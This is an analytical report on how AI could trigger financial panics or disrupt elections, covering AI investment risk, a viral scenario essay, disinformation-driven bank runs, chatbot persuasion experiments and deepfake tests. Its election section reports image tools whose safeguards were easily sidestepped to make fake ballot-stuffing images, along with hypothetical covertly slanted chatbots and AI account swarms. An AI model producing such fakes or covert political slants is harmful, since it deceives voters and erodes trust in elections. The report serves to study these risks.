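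By a rough calculation, the data centres need to earn $225 billion a year after running costs to give investors a 10% return on the $1 trillion spent in 2025 and 2026. This assumes that half the money buys chips that last five years and half buys buildings and power equipment that last 20. Replacing them as they wear out costs $125 billion a year, and the return adds $100 billion. If the chips last only three years, the total rises to about $290 billion.

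Amazon's cloud sales are now $184 billion a year, about $52 billion more than a year earlier. Several companies growing at that pace could plausibly justify what they have spent so far, although sales are not profit and many cloud customers do not use AI. The $5.5 trillion planned by 2030 would be much harder to justify. On the same assumptions, with chips that last five years, it would have to earn more than $1.2 trillion a year.

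The evidence on how long chips last is mixed. Faster new chips make old ones less valuable, but the current shortage has kept older chips in demand. That demand supports the optimists' case only while the shortage continues.

Investors in AI could lose money even if the technology advances rapidly. Many shareholders never recovered their money after Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, although the country kept the railways. Competition could similarly pass most of AI's benefits to customers through lower prices. However, strong demand for AI makes a sudden collapse in spending less likely. It would also help lenders recover more from a bankrupt data-centre owner, because the building would be easier to sell.

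### Polls and probabilities

In the Fed survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). This shows that concern is rising, but the survey gives no probabilities. It took place in September and October, before November's sell-off. The published percentages all fit a panel of 23 people, about the number the Fed usually asks, so 87% would be 20 people. Their worries included cyberattacks and complicated financing as well as a fall in share prices.

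In October 2025, 54% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America said AI shares were in a bubble. They may still be right, but the S&P 500 has risen about 10% since then, and anyone who sold at the time because of the survey has missed more than a year of gains.

Option prices imply probabilities, but only for share prices. EconoTimes reports that the VIX, an index of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move, had climbed to 27.7 by 18 November. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8% over the next month (27.7 ÷ √12), or roughly a one-in-six chance of a fall of more than 8%. The true chance is probably lower, because investors pay extra for protection against losses.

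The chance that an AI bust causes a banking crisis depends on how likely a bust is and how likely a bust is to cause a crisis. The table multiplies estimates of these two probabilities for the United States over five years. A bust here means a deep, lasting cut in AI investment.

| Chance of a bust | If 5% of busts cause a crisis | If 15% do | If 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9% |
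| 50% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 21% |

All four of the BIS's historical examples of booms ended in a bust, but the BIS chose them to illustrate that pattern, so they do not show that a bust is certain. Banking panics accompanied or followed three of the booms, all of which came before the United States had deposit insurance. The only modern example, the dot-com boom, did not lead to a banking crisis.

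A 50% chance of an AI bust in the next five years and a 15% chance that a bust would cause a financial crisis seem reasonable, which gives about a 7.5% chance of a crisis caused by the end of the boom. Based on historical rates, the chance of a US banking crisis from any cause over five years is 17%, or 9% if only the 2007 crisis counts. A 30% forecast for a crisis caused by the AI boom alone would require, for example, a 90% chance of a bust and a one-in-three chance that the bust causes a banking crisis. That forecast would be hard to defend while bank capital is near record levels, but easier if banks and the funds they lend to take on much more AI debt.

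## Can a fake image or a scenario essay start a financial panic?

False news has pushed share prices down several times, and in February 2026 a piece of fiction about AI probably did the same. None of these falls stopped a bank or a market from working. To cause that kind of failure, a story would have to make people act in ways that are hard to reverse, such as emptying their bank accounts.

### Two false reports

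At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers falsely reported on the Associated Press's Twitter account that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by nearly 1% within about three minutes, cutting its companies' market value by $136 billion. The Associated Press disowned the message, the White House said the president was fine, and prices had recovered by about 1:13 p.m. The hackers used no AI, though trading programs that scan headlines probably sped up the fall.

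On 22 May 2023, an image that appeared to show smoke rising beside the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. One account that shared it, "Bloomberg Feed", had a paid verification badge but no connection to the news agency. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% at most. The Dow Jones lost about 80 points in four minutes and recovered by 10:13 a.m., before the local fire department denied the story at 10:27. Investors may have noticed that no reporter or witness had described an explosion at one of the best-known buildings in the country.

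The hacked message moved prices about three times as much as the Pentagon image, even though it included no picture. The comparison is rough because the two claims were different, but it suggests that investors care more about who reports something than about how realistic the evidence looks. A forger could also have made the Pentagon image with ordinary photo-editing software, so AI probably accounted for little of the small fall that followed it.

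The next fake could fool traders for longer, because an attacker can now use AI agents to post matching videos from several angles and run hundreds of accounts that pose as witnesses. Traders could then no longer spot a fake by its lack of supporting evidence. They would have to wait for someone trustworthy to check, which takes minutes for an explosion but much longer for a rumour about a bank's losses.

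### The Citrini essay

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay written as a memo from June 2028. James van Geelen, the firm's chief executive, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote it, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction" at the start.

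The danger in the essay is that AI works too well. The story runs as follows:

1. In 2026, companies find that AI agents can replicate software they used to buy. They demand discounts or cancel, and software firms lay off staff. Every customer that cuts 15% of its own workforce also cancels 15% of its software licences.
2. Consumers' agents search constantly for the lowest price, which destroys the profits of delivery apps, insurers and card companies that relied on people not shopping around.
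3. Office workers who lose their jobs spend less. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 to $45,000 as an Uber driver. High earners account for so much consumer spending that the whole economy weakens.
4. Companies with falling sales buy more AI to cut costs, which leads to more layoffs. The authors call this a loop with "no natural brake".
5. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds in 2027. Life insurers hold many of these loans, regulators make the insurers hold more capital against them, and markets crash in November.
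6. By June 2028, borrowers with excellent credit records are struggling to pay their mortgages. House prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco, and the authors fear for the whole $13 trillion mortgage market.

At that point unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak of October 2026.

The next day, the Dow lost 821 points, or about 1.7%. Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that DoorDash fell 6.6%, IBM nearly 13% and the private credit manager KKR 9%. The scenario essay had described DoorDash's decline in detail and named KKR among the fund managers whose shares would collapse.

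IBM's fall, the largest of the three, is the weakest evidence of the essay's influence. Anthropic had announced the same day that its coding tool could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that brings IBM a lot of maintenance work. Sharks (2026) cites this announcement and uncertainty about tariffs as other causes of the sell-off. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes the essay as a possible and only partial cause of the dip. A better test would compare the companies in the essay with similar companies that Citrini left out.

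It is also unclear how long the effect lasted, because war with Iran soon gave investors another reason to sell. Shares kept falling until late March, but the S&P 500 had set a new record by August.

### The rebuttals

The scenario was set in 2028, so critics couldn't disprove it with a phone call and had to argue against it. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarised the reply as a charge of ignorance about macroeconomics. Daly lists several other replies in *The Convergence Problem*. The economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, and Noah Smith, an economics writer, called the scenario "just a scary story".

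Citadel Securities argued that higher productivity lowers costs and prices, so people can buy more. It also argued that companies adopt technology gradually, and that mass automation would make computing power scarce and expensive. Companies would stop replacing workers once computing cost more than the workers did, which is the kind of natural brake the essay rules out. The firm cited rising job adverts for software engineers as evidence that the spiral had not begun.

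### Can higher productivity reduce total demand?

The essay depends on this step, and one of its own examples can be used to test it. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million that workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices.

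Total demand falls only if these people spend or invest less of the money than the workers did. Suppose the workers spent 90% of it, or $27 million, and the new recipients spend or invest 60%, or $18 million. Demand then falls by $9 million, and the shops that lose those sales cut their own spending. If the recipients also invest the remaining 40% in data centres, demand does not fall.

The essay's "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches consumers, has a similar problem. Statisticians count what somebody buys, plus unsold stock, and companies don't keep producing things they can't sell. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, so if it fell by 5%, all other spending would have to rise by about 12% to keep GDP level.

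History supports half of the essay's argument. British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%, according to figures the economist Robert Allen used to describe this period, now known as Engels' pause. So workers can miss out on most of the gains from new technology for decades. But factory owners reinvested their profits, and the economy kept growing. The comparison is weak because Britain had 60 years to adjust, compared with only two in the essay's scenario.

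A productivity gain can therefore reduce demand for a while, if income moves quickly to people who save it and the central bank doesn't make up the difference. The Federal Reserve normally responds to falling demand by cutting interest rates, and it now has plenty of room to cut. For Citrini's scenario to happen, that response would also have to fail.

The financial half of the chain is more plausible than the spiral. The Japanese bank MUFG concluded in June 2026 that private credit alone was not a systemic risk to banks but might become a problem for insurers, which take the first serious losses in the essay.

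### The essay's dates and the data so far

The table compares Citrini's claims with American data up to 4 December 2026.

| In the essay | In the data |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 close to 8,000 by October 2026 | Record close of 7,822 on 6 October |
| GDP growing at mid-to-high single-digit rates before inflation in 2026 | 3.4% after inflation in the third quarter, so probably about 7% before it |
| Largest technology companies investing $150–200 billion a quarter in data centres around 2027 | About $200 billion a quarter in 2026 |
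| Pay falling after inflation in 2026 | Hourly pay up 3% in a year, prices up 3.7% |
| Ten-year government bond yield falling from 4.3% to 3.2% in the four months after October 2026 | 5.02% on 4 December |
| Unemployment of 10.2% in June 2028 | 4.0% in November 2026 |
| S&P 500 down 38% from its October peak by June 2028 | Down 6.7% from its 6 October record on 4 December |

The share price record comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026), the growth figure from Pringle's *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (2026), and the investment figure from Ma's *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (2026).

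The first three claims were close, but anyone who expected the AI boom to continue would have made similar ones. Real pay also fell, as claimed, but for a different reason. *US stocks rise to a new record* (Choe, 2026) attributes higher inflation to the war with Iran, which raised oil prices.

Bond yields are the best early test because they distinguish Citrini's scenario from an ordinary boom. Yields should fall if investors expect consumers to stop spending. But they have risen, and traders put the chance of a Fed rate rise in December at about 95%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). High oil prices may be hiding some weakness in demand, but there is little sign of the spiral so far.

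The jobs data are harder to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones. Unemployment still fell, because about 178,000 people left the workforce. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports the largest losses in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transport and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000). Mass layoffs of office workers in private companies would show up mainly in other sectors. However, Pringle reports that Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics told clients the labour market's adjustment to AI had "barely begun", because firms tend to restructure during downturns. A recession with another cause could still set off the layoffs in the essay.

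Shares are now falling for nearly the opposite reason to the one in Citrini's essay, in which AI companies keep setting records while the rest of the economy declines. Xinhua reports that investors were selling AI shares on 4 December partly because OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below its target.

Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of the "Citrini scenario" at 29% in June 2026, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026). The resolution criteria require at least three of five events before July 2028:

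- unemployment above 10%
- a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500
- a fall of more than 10% in a year in big-city house prices
- workers' share of national income below 50%
- falling consumer prices

None of the five mentions AI, so a severe recession unrelated to AI could count. The 29% looks high, since US unemployment has exceeded 10% only twice since the Second World War, in 1982–83 and 2020. Traders were also exchanging less than $1,000 a day at the time, so anyone who thought the price was wrong had little chance to profit from correcting it.

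In June, Citrini described itself as "medium-term bullish" on the American economy and shares (Citrini (2026), in *Macro Memo*), and it was not betting on its scenario.

### Would customers move deposits because of a rumour?

In early 2025, the British research company Say No to Disinfo and communications firm Fenimore Harper tested whether AI-generated disinformation could prompt bank customers to move their money. They used AI to produce false news stories saying that customers' money was not safe and memes that seemed to joke about a bank's security, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). Tech Monitor reports that in a poll of 500 British residents, 33.6% of those who saw such material said they were extremely likely to move their money, and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to.

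The researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to move money, and that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million. If both figures describe the same campaign, each person would move about £2,500 on average. British deposit insurance covers £120,000 per person at each bank, so these customers would not lose money by staying.

The poll only measured what people said they would do. Moving an account takes effort and gives people time to read the bank's denial. The psychologists Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb estimated in 2016 that people act on their intentions only about half the time. A larger problem is that survey participants read what the researchers give them, while most people scroll past adverts. If only 1% of viewers read the rumour as carefully as the participants did, £10 of advertising would shift about £10,000. A campaign to move £1 billion would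 then cost £1 million instead of £10,000, which a hostile state could still easily afford.

The test is therefore good evidence that AI can write a convincing rumour cheaply, but how many people would act on the rumour remains poorly evidenced. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the case as a hazard because no bank run took place (OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025)).

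Past rumours have caused both limited scares and serious bank runs. In May 2019, false WhatsApp messages claimed that Britain's Metro Bank was about to close. Customers queued at some branches to empty their safe-deposit boxes, and the bank's shares fell by about 10%, but it stayed open and raised new capital that week. In June 2014, emails and text messages spread rumours about First Investment Bank in Bulgaria, a week after another large Bulgarian bank had collapsed. Customers withdrew 800 million leva, about €400 million, in a few hours. The bank closed its branches early and survived with government support. The Bulgarian run was an institutional shock, and it happened without generative AI.

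Recent events had made both banks vulnerable to rumours, regardless of how well the rumours were written. Metro Bank had recently admitted to an accounting error, and Bulgarians had just seen depositors lose access to their money. AI makes it cheaper to send out rumours about every bank at once, so that a rumour is already circulating when a bank gets into real trouble.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

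The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used a run on a sound bank as an example. A published forecast that a bank will fail can likewise make the failure more likely. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to that chance. A forecaster who publishes 2% raises the true chance to 3%, so the forecast is too low. The accurate forecast is 4%, because 2% plus half of 4% is 4%.

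Warnings can also reduce the danger. If each percentage point in the forecast led supervisors to take precautions that subtracted half a point, the accurate forecast would be about 1.3%. A forecaster can therefore be right even when the audience reacts, as long as the reaction is predictable. The reaction becomes unpredictable when depositors are close to the tipping point of the bank-run model, where a small change in their expectations makes everyone want to withdraw their money.

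Citrini's essay could have become partly self-fulfilling. In its scenario, boards lay off staff because their share prices have collapsed, so a real sell-off might have pushed boards to do the same. Unemployment was 4% nine months later, which suggests few did. The essay could also have made its scenario less likely, for instance if private credit funds responded by lending less to software companies.

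### Why no institution failed

The falls in 2013, 2023 and February 2026 were all smaller than 2%. American exchanges halt all trading only after the S&P 500 has fallen 7% in a day, and few investors borrow so much that a 1% fall forces them to sell. A fall of the same size could do more damage when investors have borrowed more, which is one reason the debt behind the AI boom matters here too.

Share prices also recover because correcting them is profitable. Anyone who knew in 2013 that the White House was undamaged could buy cheap shares and sell them minutes later. Depositors gain nothing by staying with a bank that others are leaving, so the main protections against a false rumour about a bank are deposit insurance and a central bank that can lend quickly.

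A partly true rumour would be harder to stop than an entirely false one. Silicon Valley Bank had lost $1.8 billion when its depositors fled. If an attacker had exaggerated that loss with forged documents, the bank would have had to confirm the loss while disputing its size.

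## How could AI change an election result or destroy trust in it?

AI could affect an election by changing how people vote, deceiving them about a fact or a voting rule, helping attackers disrupt the running of the vote, or making people doubt a true result. If chatbots persuaded 2% of voters to switch sides, AI might have changed the result, but this would not be an institutional shock if the election ran normally and the winner took office. It would be an institutional shock if half the country rejected the count, even if AI had changed nobody's vote. Evidence that AI is persuasive is therefore little help in judging whether it can discredit an election.

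### What the persuasion experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, AI moved them 9.4 points towards the position it argued for. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

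The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, although many commentators had feared it most. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points but made some models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025 (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, 2025). More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes, according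 to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

Newer models have overtaken human campaigners in these tests. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In one test, chatbots raised support for a pro-immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video.

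*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat elite debaters at persuasion by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. It still led the debaters after they had practised against it. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, which cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

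In every experiment that followed people up, most of the effect had gone within weeks or months.

| Experiment | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (policies) | 9.4 points | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 (candidates) | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters | About a third left after more than a month, across all the experiments |
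| Chen and colleagues, 2025 (immigration policy) | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (policies) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

The human persuaders' effect in the last experiment faded at least as much, from 7.3 points to 0.4. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or repeat them, though it is not yet clear whether repetition makes the effect last.

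### Why paid conversations overstate the effect

A shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote, since a committed Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 still votes for Trump. The participants had also agreed to take part and knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Most experiments measured the effect before anyone on the other side could reply.

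The greatest difference between these experiments and a real campaign is that researchers pay people to talk to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how many people would do so after seeing an advert on Meta's social networks. Even with an offer of $1, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. The researchers estimated that these would yield 57,000 votes, assuming that each conversation worked as well as in the survey and that support for a policy translated directly into votes.

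They put the cost of each vote at $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 for video adverts. But the comparison favours the chatbot. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. They made no such reduction for chatbots. At 14%, a vote won by video would cost about $7. Newer chatbots are roughly one and a half to two times as persuasive as adverts, which would not close that gap.

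Ben Tappin, who also worked on both Hackenburg studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it. But AI's reach could grow quickly. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

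### Could AI overturn a one-point margin?

Suppose that 10 million people vote, and that without AI Linden would beat Marsh by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of 100,000 votes. Marsh needs just over 50,000 of Linden's voters to switch, because each one takes a vote from Linden and adds one to Marsh. The number who switch is:

voters reached × share persuadable × share of those persuaded − votes the other side's AI wins back

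The table applies this to three invented campaigns. A voter is "reached" if they have a real conversation, and "persuadable" if they support Linden but might change sides.

| Marsh's campaign | Reached | Persuadable | Persuaded | Votes switched | Won back by Linden | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every voter sees an advert for a chatbot | 0.9% | 20% | 25% | 4,500 | 2,250 | 0.045 points |
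| AI texts every voter, and a tenth reply at length | 10% | 20% | 25% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 0.5 points |
| An ally slants a chatbot that half of voters use | 50% | 20% | 5% | 50,000 | 0 | 1 point |

The first two rows assume that 5% of the people reached switch (20% × 25%), which matches the roughly five-point effect that remained after five weeks in the immigration experiment. That is generous for a choice between candidates. Multiplying an experiment's average effect by the share of people who are persuadable is a common mistake. The average already includes those who did not change their minds, so this would count them twice.

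Only the third campaign produces a tie. Its chatbot is the least persuasive, but it reaches far more people, and Linden has no equivalent. If both sides had equally good AI and equal reach, their efforts would roughly cancel out. So the companies that supply chatbots may matter more than the campaigns that use them, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues raise. Chen and colleagues worry about outsiders gaining control of a model that voters trust.

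A secret slant would be risky because anyone can question a public chatbot and compare its answers. If researchers discovered it after the vote, Linden's supporters would have good grounds to demand a new election. The discovery could be an institutional shock even if the slant had changed too few votes to affect the result.

Some elections are much closer than this one. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. At $74 each, 537 votes would cost about $40,000. But nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close, and in such a race an ordinary advert or bad weather could also have changed the result.

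### Lies about facts and voting rules

A lie about voting rules can change an election result without changing anyone's political opinions, for example by convincing one candidate's supporters that their polling station has moved or that the vote is a day later than it is. AI makes such lies cheap to produce. A fake recording of President Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting in a 2024 primary reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024).

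These lies are easy to discover when they are sent to many people. Linden loses one vote for each supporter who stays at home, so Marsh would need to keep 100,000 of them at home. If 5% of those who received a false message believed it and stayed at home, it would have to reach 2 million people. Journalists and election officials would soon hear of it and could publish a correction. Both this tactic and a fake recording of a candidate are more dangerous in a small local election, or in the last hours of voting, when a correction may come too late.

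Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether chatbots would help or hinder people who spread election lies. The researchers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by non-citizens, based on the social media feeds of election deniers. All six consistently refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but they made some factual errors. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one case where Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker would not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

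The results for images, audio and video were much worse. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing a pile of postal ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The researchers also asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, and most answered wrongly, sometimes about images they had generated themselves. They still failed in a later test, after a California law began requiring AI companies to offer free detection tools.

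Some safeguards were easy to get round. Asked for a scene of ballot tampering, Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, but Gemini put the ballots back on request. By October, Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark to its images, and Meta AI produced a fake presidential order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved, responding to such requests with cartoons.

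These tests measured what the tools can do, not how many voters would be fooled. They show that voters should not rely on chatbots to check suspicious pictures. Chatbots are more likely to give a sound answer when a false claim is typed as text.

### Attacks on the running of the vote

Attackers could use AI to break into voter registers, disable the computers that check voters in, or post false totals on an official results website. The models that broke into a well-defended simulated company network in December could presumably help, though breaking into a network does not by itself change the vote count. Nearly all American votes leave a paper record, so officials can recount them by hand. Damage to a voter register on election day would be harder to fix, because people who leave a long queue may not come back.

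American election offices now have less federal help against such attacks. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*) that the federal government had withdrawn much of the training, free security services and threat information it used to provide. He said many local officials would now refuse federal help because they no longer trust the government. The states run American elections, and Hendrix found a rough consensus among state officials at a summer 2026 conference that they had filled the gaps in time for the midterms.

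AI agents could also overwhelm election offices without breaking into anything, by sending thousands of plausible complaints and records requests. Election officials already receive threats of violence that stem from false claims about elections, and AI could make a small group of abusers look like a much larger one.

A fairly crude attack may be the most likely to cause a shock. Hackers could change the totals on a results website for 20 minutes before officials restore the correct ones. No votes would have changed, but millions of people would have a genuine screenshot showing the losing candidate ahead.

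### Could AI accounts imitate public opinion?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns that one operator could run thousands of AI-controlled accounts as a "swarm". Older networks of automated accounts are easy to spot because they post near-identical messages on a schedule. In a swarm, each account would have its own identity, memory and style. The accounts would coordinate towards a shared goal, learn from people's reactions and need little human supervision.

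Their main fear is false consensus. People judge what is true or acceptable partly by what others seem to think, and they trust an opinion more when many people appear to have reached it independently. Suppose 100 residents discuss a local vote count online, and ten of them think it was rigged. An operator adds 40 AI accounts that agree with those ten. The share alleging fraud rises from 10% to 36%, although no resident has changed their mind. A newcomer may then conclude that the suspicion is common, and some residents may start to doubt the count too.

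Human-run operations have a poor record of changing votes. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to human labour being expensive and slow, and AI would make the work cheaper and faster. But cheaper labour does not by itself give an account followers. To do better, a swarm of AI-run accounts would have to reach people who are not already looking for its message, for example by joining local groups and taking part for months before an election.

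Hybrid operations, in which people use AI tools, already exist. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives reportedly tried to place almost 100 false stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some outlets published them. People still chose the targets and ran the operation, so this was not a swarm.

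In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence as of October 2026 that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale. They expect hybrid operations to come first, because human strategists provide local knowledge and credibility. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a successful swarm would look like ordinary users. Platforms can find one more easily than outside researchers because they can see which accounts share devices, payment details or login patterns.

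### Doubt about a true result

Schroeder and colleagues (2025) also forecast that swarms could spread doubts about election commissions and courts until some voters accept emergency measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting a certified result. Of the outcomes in their forecast, this comes closest to an institutional shock. It requires less persuasion than winning an election does, because a losing candidate's supporters already want to believe that their side won.

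AI fakes can also make voters doubt real evidence. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gets from dismissing a real recording as fake. Suppose voters hear 100 damaging recordings of politicians, and the politicians deny all of them. If voters know that five are fake, but not which five, they should think any one recording is 95% likely to be real, but if 40 are fake, that falls to 60%. A politician caught on a real recording therefore benefits from fakes of other politicians, even if nobody has faked a recording of that politician.

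The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can win back support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the false claim won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before AI could make convincing video cheaply, so people may now be more likely to believe a politician who falsely calls a real video fake.

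A losing candidate could dismiss genuine footage of an orderly count as AI-made, and a government that had rigged the vote could dismiss genuine footage of ballot stuffing in the same way. The liar's dividend can therefore discredit a true result or protect a false one. Protecting a false result may be the greater danger in countries where many disputes reflect real fraud. The best safeguard is evidence that doesn't depend on video. If every polling station publishes its count, and each party's observers sign and keep a copy, anyone can add up the counts and check the total.

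### Is false content limited by supply or demand?

Sceptics argue that the cost of making false content was never the main obstacle. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the 78 uses of AI they examined from the 2024 elections were not meant to deceive anyone. They estimated that making each deceptive one without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. Old methods, such as misleading edits or footage from a different event, remained far more common.

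They argue that the real limit is demand. People look for stories that fit what they already believe, and they don't much care how good the evidence is. Partisans already have more false stories than they can read, and better fakes will not convince their opponents. Attention is limited too. Someone who reads 50 posts a day will still read 50 if AI produces ten times as many false posts, so the new posts mostly compete with the old ones. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues likewise expect that most people will keep reading little political news and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve.

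This argument is strong for fake pictures and articles but weaker for chatbots. A voter who asks a chatbot which candidate would lower rents already wants an answer, is likely to read it, and may not have a firm view. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed the AI's position supported it after the conversation. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who already agree can be persuaded, though the effect faded and the participants were paid.

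Demand for false stories probably also jumps on the night of a narrow defeat, when millions of people want to believe their side did not really lose. If the sceptics' theory is right, false evidence of fraud would spread fast then, but an old video with a new caption would work almost as well as a deepfake, so AI would be responsible for little of the resulting shock.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that their analysis may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where rival parties already reach most voters. Schroeder and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that conflict-affected African states such as Mali and Ethiopia are more vulnerable because their news organisations and regulators are weaker. However, only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of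 news in a survey of 38 African countries. An AI campaign there would first reach the connected minority, which includes many journalists, officials and religious leaders. They could repeat a false story on the radio to listeners who have no way to trace it.

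## Did AI disrupt elections as predicted?

Countries with about half the world's population held national elections in 2024, when almost anyone could clone a politician's voice for a few dollars. Many forecasters expected AI to disrupt some of those elections, and those predictions can now be checked against three years of results.

### The predictions for 2024

The best-known warning came from the World Economic Forum, which surveyed 1,490 experts in autumn 2023 for its *Global Risks Report 2024*. They ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. The Forum linked this ranking to elections, naming seven countries that were about to vote, and expected "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". It said deepfake videos, cloned voices and counterfeit websites would increase the danger, and that disrupted elections could lead to civil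 unrest.

In the United States, 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts had warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud.

Sceptics had also made predictions, though neither side gave a probability. When Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that it would not cause a wave of misinformation, because making false content is easy but getting people to see it is hard. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they noted that people had voiced similar fears about AI before the 2020 US election.

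The table shows what happened in the seven countries the Forum named.

| Election in 2024 | How it went | Best-known uses of AI |
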